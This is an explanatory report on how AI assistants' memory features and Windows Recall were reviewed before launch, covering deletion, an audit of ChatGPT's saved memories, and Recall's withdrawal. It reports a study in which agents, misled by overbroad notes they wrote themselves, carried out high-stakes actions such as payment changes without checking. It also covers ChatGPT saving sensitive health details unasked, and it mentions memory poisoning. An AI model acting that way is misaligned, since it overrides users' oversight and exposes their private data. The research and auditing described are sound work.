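# Memory and personalization in AI assistants: how the features were reviewed before launch, what went wrong, and what a standard should require

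## How assistants remember users, and what a review before launch covers

A memory feature lets an AI assistant carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they receive. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in April 2024, and Claude and Gemini now have their own. With memory on, a user who once mentioned being vegetarian can get meatless dinner suggestions months later. The company also holds a growing file on each user, which can change the assistant's answers without the user noticing. What a company should check before launch depends largely on how the feature works.

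### Text kept outside the model

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) compares it to a stateless function, which takes in text, returns text, and retains nothing afterward. The model seems to remember earlier parts of a chat because the application sends it the whole conversation so far along with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, gives this as the rule for Claude and notes that the earlier replies in the history can be made up by the programmer. A trial option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests, but only until five minutes after the last request. When the user opens a new chat, the history is empty.

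The model also doesn't learn during a chat. Training produces a fixed file of numbers, and the company's servers load the same file for every user. Companies may use chats to train later models, which raises its own privacy questions, but that is separate from memory.

Memory features get round the limitation by storing text somewhere else and putting some of it back into the model's input. Willison calls this "a relatively simple prompting trick", and so it is, although the machinery around it has grown. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, divides that machinery into summarising, storing and retrieving. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, counts deletion among the basic operations as well. That makes four:

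- Writing turns part of a conversation into something worth keeping. A language model usually does this, so the words in the memory are often the machine's and not the user's.
- Storing puts the new text with the old, which can mean adding an entry, merging two or overwriting one.
- Retrieving picks out stored text and inserts it into the model's input beside the user's new message.
- Deleting removes an entry, though not necessarily everything that the system made from it.

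The operations form a loop in which memory shapes each reply and is then updated using that reply, so one bad entry can distort a long run of later answers. In slightly simplified notation from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the reply at step *t* is *a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *R*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ)), where *x*ₜ is the new message, *M*ₜ the current memory, *R* the retrieval step and π the model. The next state of the memory is *M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *U* covers all writing to the memory and tidying of it.

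### One illness, three designs

Suppose a user named Nora asks an assistant for a half-marathon training plan and adds that she has epilepsy. She never mentions the epilepsy again. What happens to that remark depends on which of three designs the assistant uses.

The oldest method is a list of notes. In ChatGPT's original version of this method, the model could call a small tool during a conversation to record a note such as "Has epilepsy". These notes are called saved memories, and the user can read and delete them. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a rebuilt memory system, the tool needed strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something, so Nora's passing remark might well have left no note. If it did leave one, the note went into a list separate from the chat, and ChatGPT showed a notice that it had updated its memory. The software then added the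 note to the input of her later conversations, whether or not they were related to running.

Claude's current memory is also a list, but the user doesn't have to ask for things to be saved. Anthropic's help article *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a set of topics that the system saves while the user chats and that the user can open, edit or delete one at a time. By default, the system does not save health information. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, a one-time notice lets Nora choose to include sensitive topics. If she does, the system saves such remarks from then on, but does not add earlier ones.

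With chat-history memory, a separate process reads many past conversations and writes a background profile without the user asking for it. OpenAI calls this process "dreaming". Nora's remark can end up in the profile even if it didn't sound important when she made it. It can appear later in a description of a runner with epilepsy who prefers to train in the evening, with each detail drawn from a different month.

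In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes getting ChatGPT to print the profile it had on him. The profile had paragraphs on his programming interests, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, then a technical section with his device, his average message length and the share of his recent messages that counted as "good interaction quality" (25%). The software inserted this summary into every new chat. Willison had found out about it by accident when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and the result included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. A profile like this is close to a persistent user model, meaning everything a system keeps and infers about one person and uses to shape later answers.

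Nora can see less of what an assistant remembers about her when it keeps a profile than when it keeps a list. ChatGPT now offers a memory summary, a readable digest of what it remembers. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". If Nora finds no mention of epilepsy there, she still can't be sure that ChatGPT has no record of it. OpenAI also says that the list of sources that sometimes appears under an answer may not show every factor behind the response.

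The remaining design searches old chats instead of writing anything new. Claude can search a paying user's old chats when they are relevant to a question, and Willison found that it does so through two tools, one that searches by topic and one that fetches recent conversations. Both appear on screen when Claude uses them, and its answers link back to the relevant chats. Under this design, the only record of Nora's epilepsy is the original chat. The default on health doesn't stop Claude from finding it there, because the default governs what goes into Claude's memory, while the search covers all of a user's chats outside projects (separate workspaces with their own memory), including the one about the half-marathon.

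Some assistants can also search data stored in other services. Google lets subscribers in the United States connect Gemini to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their search history. Gemini could then find an appointment reminder from a neurologist that might mention Nora's epilepsy, even if she had never typed the word.

Real products mix the designs. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and a connected mail account in a single answer, depending on the plan and country. OpenAI has moved from a list towards a background profile, while Anthropic has moved from a profile that it refreshed once a day towards a list.

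### After Nora deletes the chat

Deleting the half-marathon chat may not remove the epilepsy from ChatGPT's memory, though most people would expect it to. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting the conversation does not automatically delete a note made from it. If Nora deletes only the note, the chat still contains the remark. To remove the fact, she has to delete both, then check the memory summary, her archived chats, her files and any connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. The option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes the system bring the subject up less often but does not delete the source.

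What happens to Claude's memory of a deleted conversation has changed with the design. Under the older daily profile, which Anthropic still describes for some business customers, the system kept the profile in sync with the user's chats, so information from a deleted conversation disappeared from the profile within 24 hours. The current design is a list of entries that users can now inspect individually, but an entry remains after its conversation is deleted until the user deletes the entry too.

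With search, deletion is simpler in principle because there is no second copy to find. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* states that deleting a chat also deletes the related activity record and anything created in the chat. Connected accounts complicate this. Google tells users who want Gemini to stop using a fact to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app that holds it. If Nora only deletes the chats, Gemini may find the neurologist's e-mail again, and if she only disconnects Gmail, an old chat may still contain details from the e-mail. If she deletes the e-mail, the change may take days to show.

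Users can avoid creating the record by using a temporary chat (called an incognito chat in Claude), which stays out of their history and adds nothing to memory. But Nora would have had to think of using one before she mentioned the epilepsy.

Copies made from other copies are even harder to delete. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a woman who tells her assistant a new door code. That evening the system writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, both containing the code, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Deleting her message removes none of these, nor the traces in the search index and last night's backup. In one of the paper's tests, with a seven-billion-parameter model writing the memory, an attacker who obtained all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Encrypting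 each item with its own key and destroying that key still left 67 recoverable from text the model had derived from the originals.

Their remedy ties the encryption key of every derived memory to the keys of everything the model saw when writing it, so that forgetting one message makes all its descendants unreadable. No secrets survived, but a lot of other material was lost too. Forgetting 1% of messages wiped out 73% of the derived memories when the system summarised whole sessions, compared with 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. How easily a company can honour a deletion request therefore depends on how its engineers had already designed the memory system.

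Besides the risk of an attacker stealing the database, there is Nora's more ordinary worry that the assistant will still repeat information after it has been deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model a made-up secret, letting the system summarise it, deleting the original record and then asking for the secret. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced the secret in roughly two thirds of cases, and never in matched runs where it had not appeared. When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, the model no longer produced the secret, but this worked because their system had kept perfect track of which summaries those were. Both experiments used research systems and planted secrets, so they don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would fail, but a company could run such a test on its own assistant.

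### The usual parts of a review

A pre-deployment review is the set of tests and decisions a company completes before it releases a model or feature. These reviews have much the same parts across the industry, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the typical ones. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

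Automated tests come first. The company runs a fixed set of prompts through the system and scores the replies with a program or another model. These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they miss any problem nobody thought to test for. The choice of what to test matters a lot for memory. When OpenAI announced *Dreaming*, it described three measures: whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date as time passes. All three measure usefulness. A system could do very well on recall and still badly fail a test of whether it keeps Nora's epilepsy out of a cover letter she asks for.

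Some tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release. Others only track progress, and a poor score doesn't delay the launch. When a company says it "tested for" a problem, outsiders should ask which kind of test it used.

Expert testers then try the system by hand and look for behaviour that seems off, including problems no score captures. Red teams, who play the attacker, try to make it misbehave. For a memory feature, they should also test for memory poisoning, in which outside content such as a web page adds false or hostile entries. After that, the company may run a small trial, usually an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. The company compares thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These figures show what people like, but people can like an assistant that agrees with them too readily.

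The last step is deciding whether to launch. One option is a staged rollout, which means releasing to a small or low-risk group first and to wider groups later. For major models, developers often publish a system card, a report on the safety testing.

### What an empty memory hides

A company could carry out all these steps carefully and still miss a fault that appears only once a user has a history. As the notation above shows, the reply depends on both the message and what the system retrieves from memory. A test that opens a new chat on a blank account measures the model with nothing retrieved, but for a regular user, the system almost always retrieves something.

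A single earlier session can be enough to change how an assistant behaves. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it, in varying words, to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded that note into a fresh session with a high-stakes task, such as changing a payment, in which the agent could find a reason to stop and check if it looked around.

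The Claude models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would both have passed a test with empty memory, because without memory they went ahead unsafely in fewer than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%.

Reading the notes helps reviewers only up to a point. They could catch many overbroad notes, since 93% of the 599 notes were broader than what the user had said. But a note's breadth did not consistently predict whether it led to unsafe actions, so someone also has to run the model with the note in place. Liang and colleagues built their scenarios so that carrying the note over was always a mistake. Their percentages therefore show how easily a note can mislead these models, not how often this happens to real users.

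Other faults build up gradually. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one patient's diabetes and her family's heart trouble, and months later includes them in a reply to a different diabetic patient. As the memory grew, an innocent question could retrieve more of it, so the fault occurred without an attack or a failure at any single step.

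To measure this, the researchers replayed a long series of harmless office tasks and froze the memory every 200 interactions. Each time, they asked the system the same 40 test questions with and without the memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the system had retrieved. In designs that search widely through old material, the violation rate rose to 30–50% on the two invented offices. In a design that keeps only recent exchanges, it stayed flat, often between 10 and 20%.

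These figures are useful because they can be compared with a run without memory. In an earlier test with real e-mails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose over time both with and without memory, because the e-mails became more sensitive as the company fell apart. A developer who only tracked complaints after launch could similarly blame memory for an increase that had another cause.

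The rates are far above what ordinary use would show, because the harder test questions were ones that at least one design had already failed in a pilot. A random set of questions gave the same upward trend at a lower level. The comparison with Nora is also inexact, because an office assistant handles many people's affairs and her account is mostly about her. A leak from one patient to another has no exact counterpart in her account, but stale facts do. In one of the study's examples, the system used an old postcode from memory although the current e-mail thread contained the correction. Nora's assistant could make the same kind of mistake if her doctor later withdrew the diagnosis.

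None of this testing looks prohibitively expensive. Asking 40 questions at every 200th interaction in a history of 4,000 would take about 800 pairs of runs for each memory design. Building realistic histories is probably harder. A small trial with users won't be enough by itself, because notes that build up over months hardly have time to form in a week or two. But a profile drawn from old chats can be full on the first day for a long-standing user, so a short trial could expose its faults, provided the company measures something besides whether people liked the answers.

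### Six questions for each launch

The assistants differ too much in design for one score to rank them, but the same questions apply to each launch. What did the company promise, especially about letting users see and delete what the system keeps? What did it say it had tested, and was the memory empty or full during the tests? What did it publish? The last two questions are easy to confuse. Anthropic says in a help article that it evaluates memory and applies safeguards to it, but outsiders can check the results of an evaluation only once someone has published them.

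The default setting also matters, because many users never open the settings. Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts and off for organisations, so individuals get it without making a decision, while employees get it only after someone decides to turn it on. What went wrong after release, and did the company, outside researchers or users find it first? What did the company then change, and did it test the change more thoroughly than the original?

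## ChatGPT's saved memories in 2024 and an outside audit of what they held

OpenAI first released ChatGPT's memory as a test. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (13 February 2024), the company said that "a small portion" of free users and Plus subscribers would get the feature that week. That meant hundreds of thousands of people, according to Fortune (2024), at a time when about 100 million used ChatGPT every week. Memory was on by default, as Quartz pointed out, so the people in the test had not opted in.

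At the end of April, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had extended memory to all Plus subscribers outside Europe and South Korea. Free, Team and Enterprise users had it by 5 September. In its update that day, OpenAI also said that, because of feedback from the test, ChatGPT now showed a "Memory updated" notice when it changed its notes, and users could open the full list from there. Without the notice, users had to go into the settings or ask ChatGPT to find out what it had saved.

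OpenAI now dates the launch to April 2024, when paying subscribers got the feature. It doesn't explain why, but presumably it doesn't count the test that began in February. If memory launched in April, the preceding eleven weeks were a trial in a staged rollout and could count as a check before launch. But the trial stored facts about real people, so any safeguard for sensitive information had to work in February.

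### What OpenAI said about sensitive information

The privacy and safety section of OpenAI's February announcement is two sentences long. In the first, OpenAI said that memory raises new questions about what the system should remember. In the second, it said it was "taking steps to assess and mitigate biases" and to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked.

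This is a fairly weak promise, because "taking steps" describes unfinished work and steering a model away from something is not the same as preventing it. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) quotes a statement from the same month in which OpenAI said it had already "taken steps". Neither version includes a test or an error rate. The memory tool's instructions didn't obviously help either. The part that Willison (2024) published the next day reads "write whatever information you want to remember", with no exception for health. OpenAI could have trained the model to be cautious instead, so the missing exception doesn't show that there was no safeguard.

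OpenAI eventually published a study of bias. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the same requests under different users' names and had a language model judge whether differences between the replies reflected harmful stereotypes. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that they did in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. Stereotypes were more likely in open-ended tasks with long replies, especially when the user asked for a story. The study is relevant to memory because ChatGPT can remember a user's name between conversations, but it didn't test other details ChatGPT might remember.

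The results are useful, but they came out in mid-October 2024, almost six weeks after the release to free users. The study includes GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July, so at least some of the testing happened after the April launch. OpenAI said it had made the method part of its standard evaluations and would use it to inform later release decisions, but it didn't say that a bad score would stop a release.

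OpenAI appears to have published no method or results on how memory handles sensitive information, and there seems to be no system card for memory. It may well have run tests internally. Outsiders can follow the wording of its help pages. In January 2026, the help page still said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details proactively. By October 2026, the main help page said instead that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it", though OpenAI kept the older assurance on a separate page about its yearly recap feature.

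Remembered health details can be useful. OpenAI's head of personalization, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, told Axios about asking ChatGPT which vaccinations to get for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, which the nurse agreed with. Under a rule against saving health information unless the user asks, people who never think to ask would lose some of this benefit.

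### Where the audited entries came from

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's database, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACM Web Conference, used records that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained this way and donated.

The 80 came from a group of 300 people whom Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited for *Bowling with ChatGPT* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants needed at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of activity. They received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey, and small extra payments for other files. The researchers collected the data between July 2025 and January 2026.

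The 80 users were not typical. Of these, 58 were men, two thirds were under 35, and nearly all lived in the United States or western Europe. Heavy users give the system more to remember, which probably raises the share of people with something sensitive stored. But people with very private chats may have been less willing to share them for a few dollars. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

ChatGPT's records include a line confirming each change to the saved memories. Dash and colleagues searched for those lines, then traced each one back to the note and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. Because the lines record changes, the entries can include notes that a user later deleted.

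The donated chats run from December 2022 to January 2026, but the entries can only date from February 2024 onward, when the tool appeared. The paper gives one set of figures for the whole period, so it can't show how well the safeguard worked in the first months. It also covers only saved memories, not the automatic profile OpenAI added in 2025.

### What the percentages mean

The best-known finding is that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a request. This figure comes from a program that searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 of the 2,050 entries. Keyword searches can miss requests, and the terms that the paper lists are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the program would have to have missed more than 900 requests for the share created without one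 to fall to half, which seems very unlikely.

A larger but more informal analysis supports the same conclusion. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had GPT-5 label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6%.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2026 account that the tool needed strong cues to save a memory. If it did, those cues were rarely instructions to save something. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a user typed "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved it as a preference. The tool was still selective. Even in conversations where it saved something, it did so for only about one message in eleven.

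OpenAI told users from the first day that ChatGPT could pick up details by itself, and the notice and the list made the notes visible to anyone who looked. The 96% figure therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT worked in secret, despite a widely shared October 2026 post claiming that it was "secretly writing a psychological profile of every user" (quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes*, 2026). The audit doesn't measure how many people looked at the notes.

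The audit found personal data in 28% of entries, where a name was enough for an entry to count. It found sensitive data in 7%, meaning what EU law calls special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) incorrectly describes the 28% as the share containing sensitive personal data.

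The 28% figure is, if anything, too low under the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A note in someone's account about the music they like would normally qualify, but the researchers instructed GPT-4o, the model that sorted the entries, to set aside general facts that don't identify anyone by themselves. The sorting was also imprecise. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time on average. For a category as small as 7%, errors on that scale could mean the true figure is much higher or lower.

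Psychological content appeared in 52% of entries. The researchers took their categories for it from work on theory of mind, the ability to recognise what other people think and feel. Some of these entries are intimate, such as one about a user who had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, but others record that one user didn't know what a Gantt chart was and that another compared their own hair to a basket of bananas. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal. Users had often stated these things outright, so the 52% figure does not mean that ChatGPT had inferred them all, or that half of its notes were diagnoses.

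The 84% figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The paper's summary presents it as the share of memories "directly grounded in user context". The overlap with only the message that triggered the memory was 47%. Some of the difference is inevitable, because a longer text contains more words to match. A memory can also share words with the user's history without being true. For example, a user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the memory "User likes Nirvana", which is a guess.

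A separate test in the same paper is more informative. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from what the user had said, again with the full history:

| Judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Reasonable inference | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows total around 185 entries, or nearly three for each person with any memories. The judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded, so some of those entries were probably fine. In one case, the judge marked a memory of a user's name as unsupported, but ChatGPT had apparently taken the name from an uploaded file.

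Most notes were reasonably faithful to the conversation, but accuracy does not protect privacy. An accurate note about an illness is still something OpenAI had said it would steer ChatGPT away from saving.

### Did ChatGPT keep to the 2024 promise?

A sensitive entry conflicts with OpenAI's statement only if the user didn't ask ChatGPT to save it. The audit doesn't report how many sensitive entries users asked for, but its other numbers are enough to calculate a minimum for how many they didn't.

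About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) were sensitive, and the program found 84 requests to save something. Even if every request had been for something sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries would have been saved without anyone asking. About 35 of the 65 people had at least one sensitive entry, but only 25 had ever made a request, so at least 10 had sensitive information saved without asking. The true numbers are probably much higher, because people are unlikely to have made requests only about sensitive facts.

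Health, the example OpenAI itself chose, appeared in 61% of the sensitive entries, or about 88. If nearly all of the 84 requests were about health, almost none of those entries were saved without a request. That's hard to believe, but the published figures don't rule it out. One entry, in Italian, records that the user has rheumatoid arthritis, and the paper doesn't say whether that user had asked for it to be saved.

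ChatGPT repeatedly saved sensitive information proactively, although this finding rests on a quick first pass that sorted the memories roughly, with little checking by hand. The more striking cases Garimella found included 23 medical records, some with drug names and doses, and two entries containing a working password or access token. About 6% of the memories in that collection identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a spouse or a colleague, who had no say in what was saved. About 65% of the memories were mundane.

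None of this shows whether the steering worked at all, because we don't know how often people mentioned something sensitive and ChatGPT left it out. There was plenty to leave out, since Karnam and colleagues found that health was the most common topic among their 300 users, at about 10%. The safeguard may have caught most of it, with the audit picking up the remainder, or it may have done very little. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and ran them on messages that ChatGPT had passed over. The share of notes with personal data rose only slightly, from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but that includes ordinary details such as names, which OpenAI never said it would avoid.

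### A test that would have caught this before launch

Before release, a company can measure how often its system saves sensitive facts that users mention in passing, because it can write the test conversations itself. In each chat, a user would mention such a fact while asking for something else, as Nora did with her epilepsy and her half-marathon. Testers would also need a second version of each chat in which the user explicitly asks ChatGPT to remember the same fact. Otherwise, a system that never saves anything about health would get a perfect score, even though OpenAI had promised to save such details on request.

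The test chats should also cover less obvious cases. One entry in the audit describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money. Most people wouldn't want that in a file, even though it doesn't name an illness. The testers should also write in several languages, because a safeguard that works in English may not work in Italian.

Scripted chats never quite match what people really type, so the company should also review real entries from the trial. This would essentially be the outside audit done earlier and with far better data. OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of accounts to sample from between February and April 2024. One entry from each of 2,000 randomly chosen accounts would be enough to measure a rate of 7% to within about one percentage point, leaving aside labelling mistakes. Reviewers would record both whether each entry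 was sensitive and whether the user had asked for it to be saved, a combination the published audit lacks.

Cost is a minor obstacle to this kind of audit. Garimella labelled all 12,112 memories for less than $10, although a serious version would need people to check the labels. Privacy is a stronger objection, because someone has to examine notes that users might not want anyone to see. But by October 2024 at the latest, OpenAI had a way to reduce that problem. In the fairness study, a language model read the private chats and passed only the overall patterns to the researchers.

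User feedback can't replace this kind of check, because people can only complain about entries they have seen. Feedback did lead to the "Memory updated" notice, which was an improvement. By the time OpenAI opened memory to free users in September, it had almost seven months of real entries it could have sampled.

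## Windows Recall, withdrawn before release in 2024

Three months after OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory on real accounts, Microsoft announced a Windows feature called Recall. This time outsiders got hold of the software before its release, and their findings helped stop the release.

Recall takes a picture of the user's screen every few seconds. Microsoft calls these pictures snapshots. Software on the PC reads the text in them and puts it into a database, so a user can find a dress they saw online last week by describing it, or scroll back through a timeline. According to Microsoft's support page *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall doesn't record audio or continuous video. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for AI, and it keeps the snapshots and the database on the machine.

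Recall keeps a lasting record of one person, and it writes, stores, retrieves and deletes much as a chatbot's memory does, though it isn't a chatbot and is separate from the memory in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It also takes in far more. Nora's epilepsy gets into a chatbot's saved memories only if she mentions it, but Recall could capture her neurologist's e-mail, the epilepsy forum she reads and a message she typed but never sent. Chatbots are starting to take in more too. In August 2026, ChatGPT's Mac app gained Computer History, an option that lets it remember what people do on their computers, as Windows Central reported in *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*.

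### From announcement to postponement

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June, the day Copilot+ PCs went on sale. It called the release a preview, but everyone who bought one of the new machines would have had access. Microsoft typically collects feedback on new features from the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished software. Recall was going to skip that stage, perhaps because hardly anyone outside the company had a PC that was meant to run it.

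Recall drew privacy complaints immediately. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, told the BBC that it could be a "privacy nightmare" (*UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*). The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked Microsoft what safeguards it had. The ICO (2024) said that companies have to look carefully for ways a product could harm people's rights, and reduce those risks, before they release it. Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, contacted the company on 22 May.

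Microsoft answered that the data stayed on the PC and that an attacker would need to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in. The second claim was wrong, because malware could take the whole record without physical access to the PC. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont described getting the software to work on a PC without the AI chip, then running widely available data-stealing malware. In *1st June 2024*, Willison (2024) quotes Beaumont as saying that Microsoft's own security software detected the malware but reacted too slowly.

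The theft was easy because the database was in plaintext, which any program that opened it could read. Ars Technica called it "trivially easy to steal" in *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024). Microsoft had described the snapshots as encrypted, probably referring to whole-disk encryption, which protects a laptop stolen while switched off but does little once the owner has signed in. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data. James Forshaw of Google's security team Project Zero also showed that the protection was poor, according to SoS-VO's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default*.

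Microsoft made two concessions, both recorded in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). On 7 June it said that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, that users would have to confirm their identity to see their snapshots, and that it had encrypted the search database. It still planned to release Recall on 18 June. On 13 June it dropped that date and said that Recall would go to Windows Insiders first, "in the coming weeks", but they did not receive it until November.

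### What stopped the launch

There is no sign that internal review caught Recall's unencrypted database. Microsoft's 7 June post mentioned "early internal testing" but reported only how people used Recall. Some preferred it to their browser history, and others used it to find a PowerPoint or go back over an online course. Microsoft may well have reviewed the security privately too. If so, the review either missed the unencrypted database or found it and didn't block the launch.

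Public pressure is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Regulators and campaigners were asking questions within two days of the announcement, but Microsoft kept its design for another two weeks. It changed the design about a week after Beaumont published his test, and it encrypted the search database in direct response to the researchers' findings. When the preview came out, Microsoft thanked "researchers and the security community" for helping to shape Recall.

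Pressure probably mattered more in the postponement itself. Microsoft announced it on the day its president, Brad Smith, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives about the company's security failures. Before the hearing, GeekWire had asked why a company that claimed to put security ahead of new features had gone forward with Recall at all. TechTarget reported that Smith told the committee "we designed it so it's off by default", although Microsoft had announced that default only six days earlier. Microsoft said it was delaying Recall because it wanted the Insiders' expertise to ensure quality and security, and did not mention any new fault.

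Outside testing therefore looks like the main cause of the withdrawal, with public pressure making the results harder for Microsoft to ignore. Microsoft had not arranged that testing. It was possible because someone obtained the unreleased software and Recall runs on the user's own machine. Nobody could have tested ChatGPT's memory the same way, because it is stored on OpenAI's servers.

Beaumont had been running the software for only about a week when he published his findings. Microsoft could have run the same test by using a PC normally until Recall had built up a record, infecting the PC with common malware, and checking whether the malware stole the record. A new PC would not have worked for this test because it would have had no snapshots to steal.

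### The two designs compared

In August, Microsoft (2024) promised Insiders a preview in October. It published the new design on 27 September, in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024).

| | Design announced in May 2024 | Design published in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On, unless the user changed the settings | Off, unless the user turns it on |
| Encryption | Database readable once the user had signed in to Windows | Snapshots and search index always encrypted, with keys held in a protected area of memory |
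| Check before viewing | None beyond signing in to Windows | Face or fingerprint, with a PIN as fallback |
| Sensitive content | Passwords and account numbers not hidden | Filter for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, on by default |
| Removal | Could be turned off but not uninstalled | Can be removed through Windows settings |

The new default dealt with the problem of consent. Under the first design, Recall would have started saving snapshots for anyone who clicked through the setup of a new PC without opening its settings. As Meyer pointed out, European regulators generally don't accept that as consent.

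Microsoft added encryption because Recall's database had been stored in plaintext. Recall now handles snapshots inside an enclave, a section of memory isolated from the rest of Windows and even from the PC's administrator. Each snapshot has its own encryption key. Searches also run inside the enclave, and only the results the user asks for are supposed to leave it.

The identity check was meant to protect against both malware and other people with access to the computer. The security expert Eva Galperin had responded to the original plan with "I've got some news for Microsoft about how domestic abuse works." The check helps, but perhaps not enough for victims of domestic abuse, because Recall accepts a PIN after setup and a partner who knows the PIN can presumably still look through everything.

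Microsoft added the filter in response to the complaint that Recall would store passwords and account numbers in full view. It built the filter with technology from Purview, a product that companies use to protect confidential data. But the filter covers only a short list of things, which doesn't include health. Nora's e-mail from the neurologist would be in the record unless she had excluded her mail program or deleted the snapshots.

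People who didn't want Recall on their PC at all could now remove it. Microsoft had recently confirmed that users couldn't uninstall it, as Digital Trends noted in *Microsoft outlines Recall security*. On computers managed by an employer or school, Microsoft removed Recall by default. Even if an administrator allows it, each employee has to choose to turn it on.

### Reviews without published results

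Microsoft listed three reviews of the new design. Its own security researchers had spent months examining it and trying to break in. An outside security company had done a design review and a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). Microsoft had also completed a Responsible AI Impact Assessment, an internal analysis of possible harms that covered fairness, privacy and four other principles.

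This is much more than OpenAI said about memory in February 2024. Microsoft also described the new design in enough detail for specialists to challenge it. But it didn't name the outside company, publish any of the security testers' findings, or say whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

Outsiders could at least test the preview, which Microsoft announced on 22 November in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). The preview went first to PCs with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, then on 6 December to those with AMD and Intel chips. Microsoft invited researchers to examine Recall's security through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws.

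Microsoft also published a list of known problems, including that Recall might save a website the user had told it to ignore if the site was open in a split screen or side panel in Microsoft's Edge browser, and that removing Recall left its program files on the disk. Microsoft said it would fix both. The first would have been an unpleasant surprise for someone who had excluded their bank's website. The staged rollout let Microsoft warn a group of volunteers about it before the feature reached everyone else.

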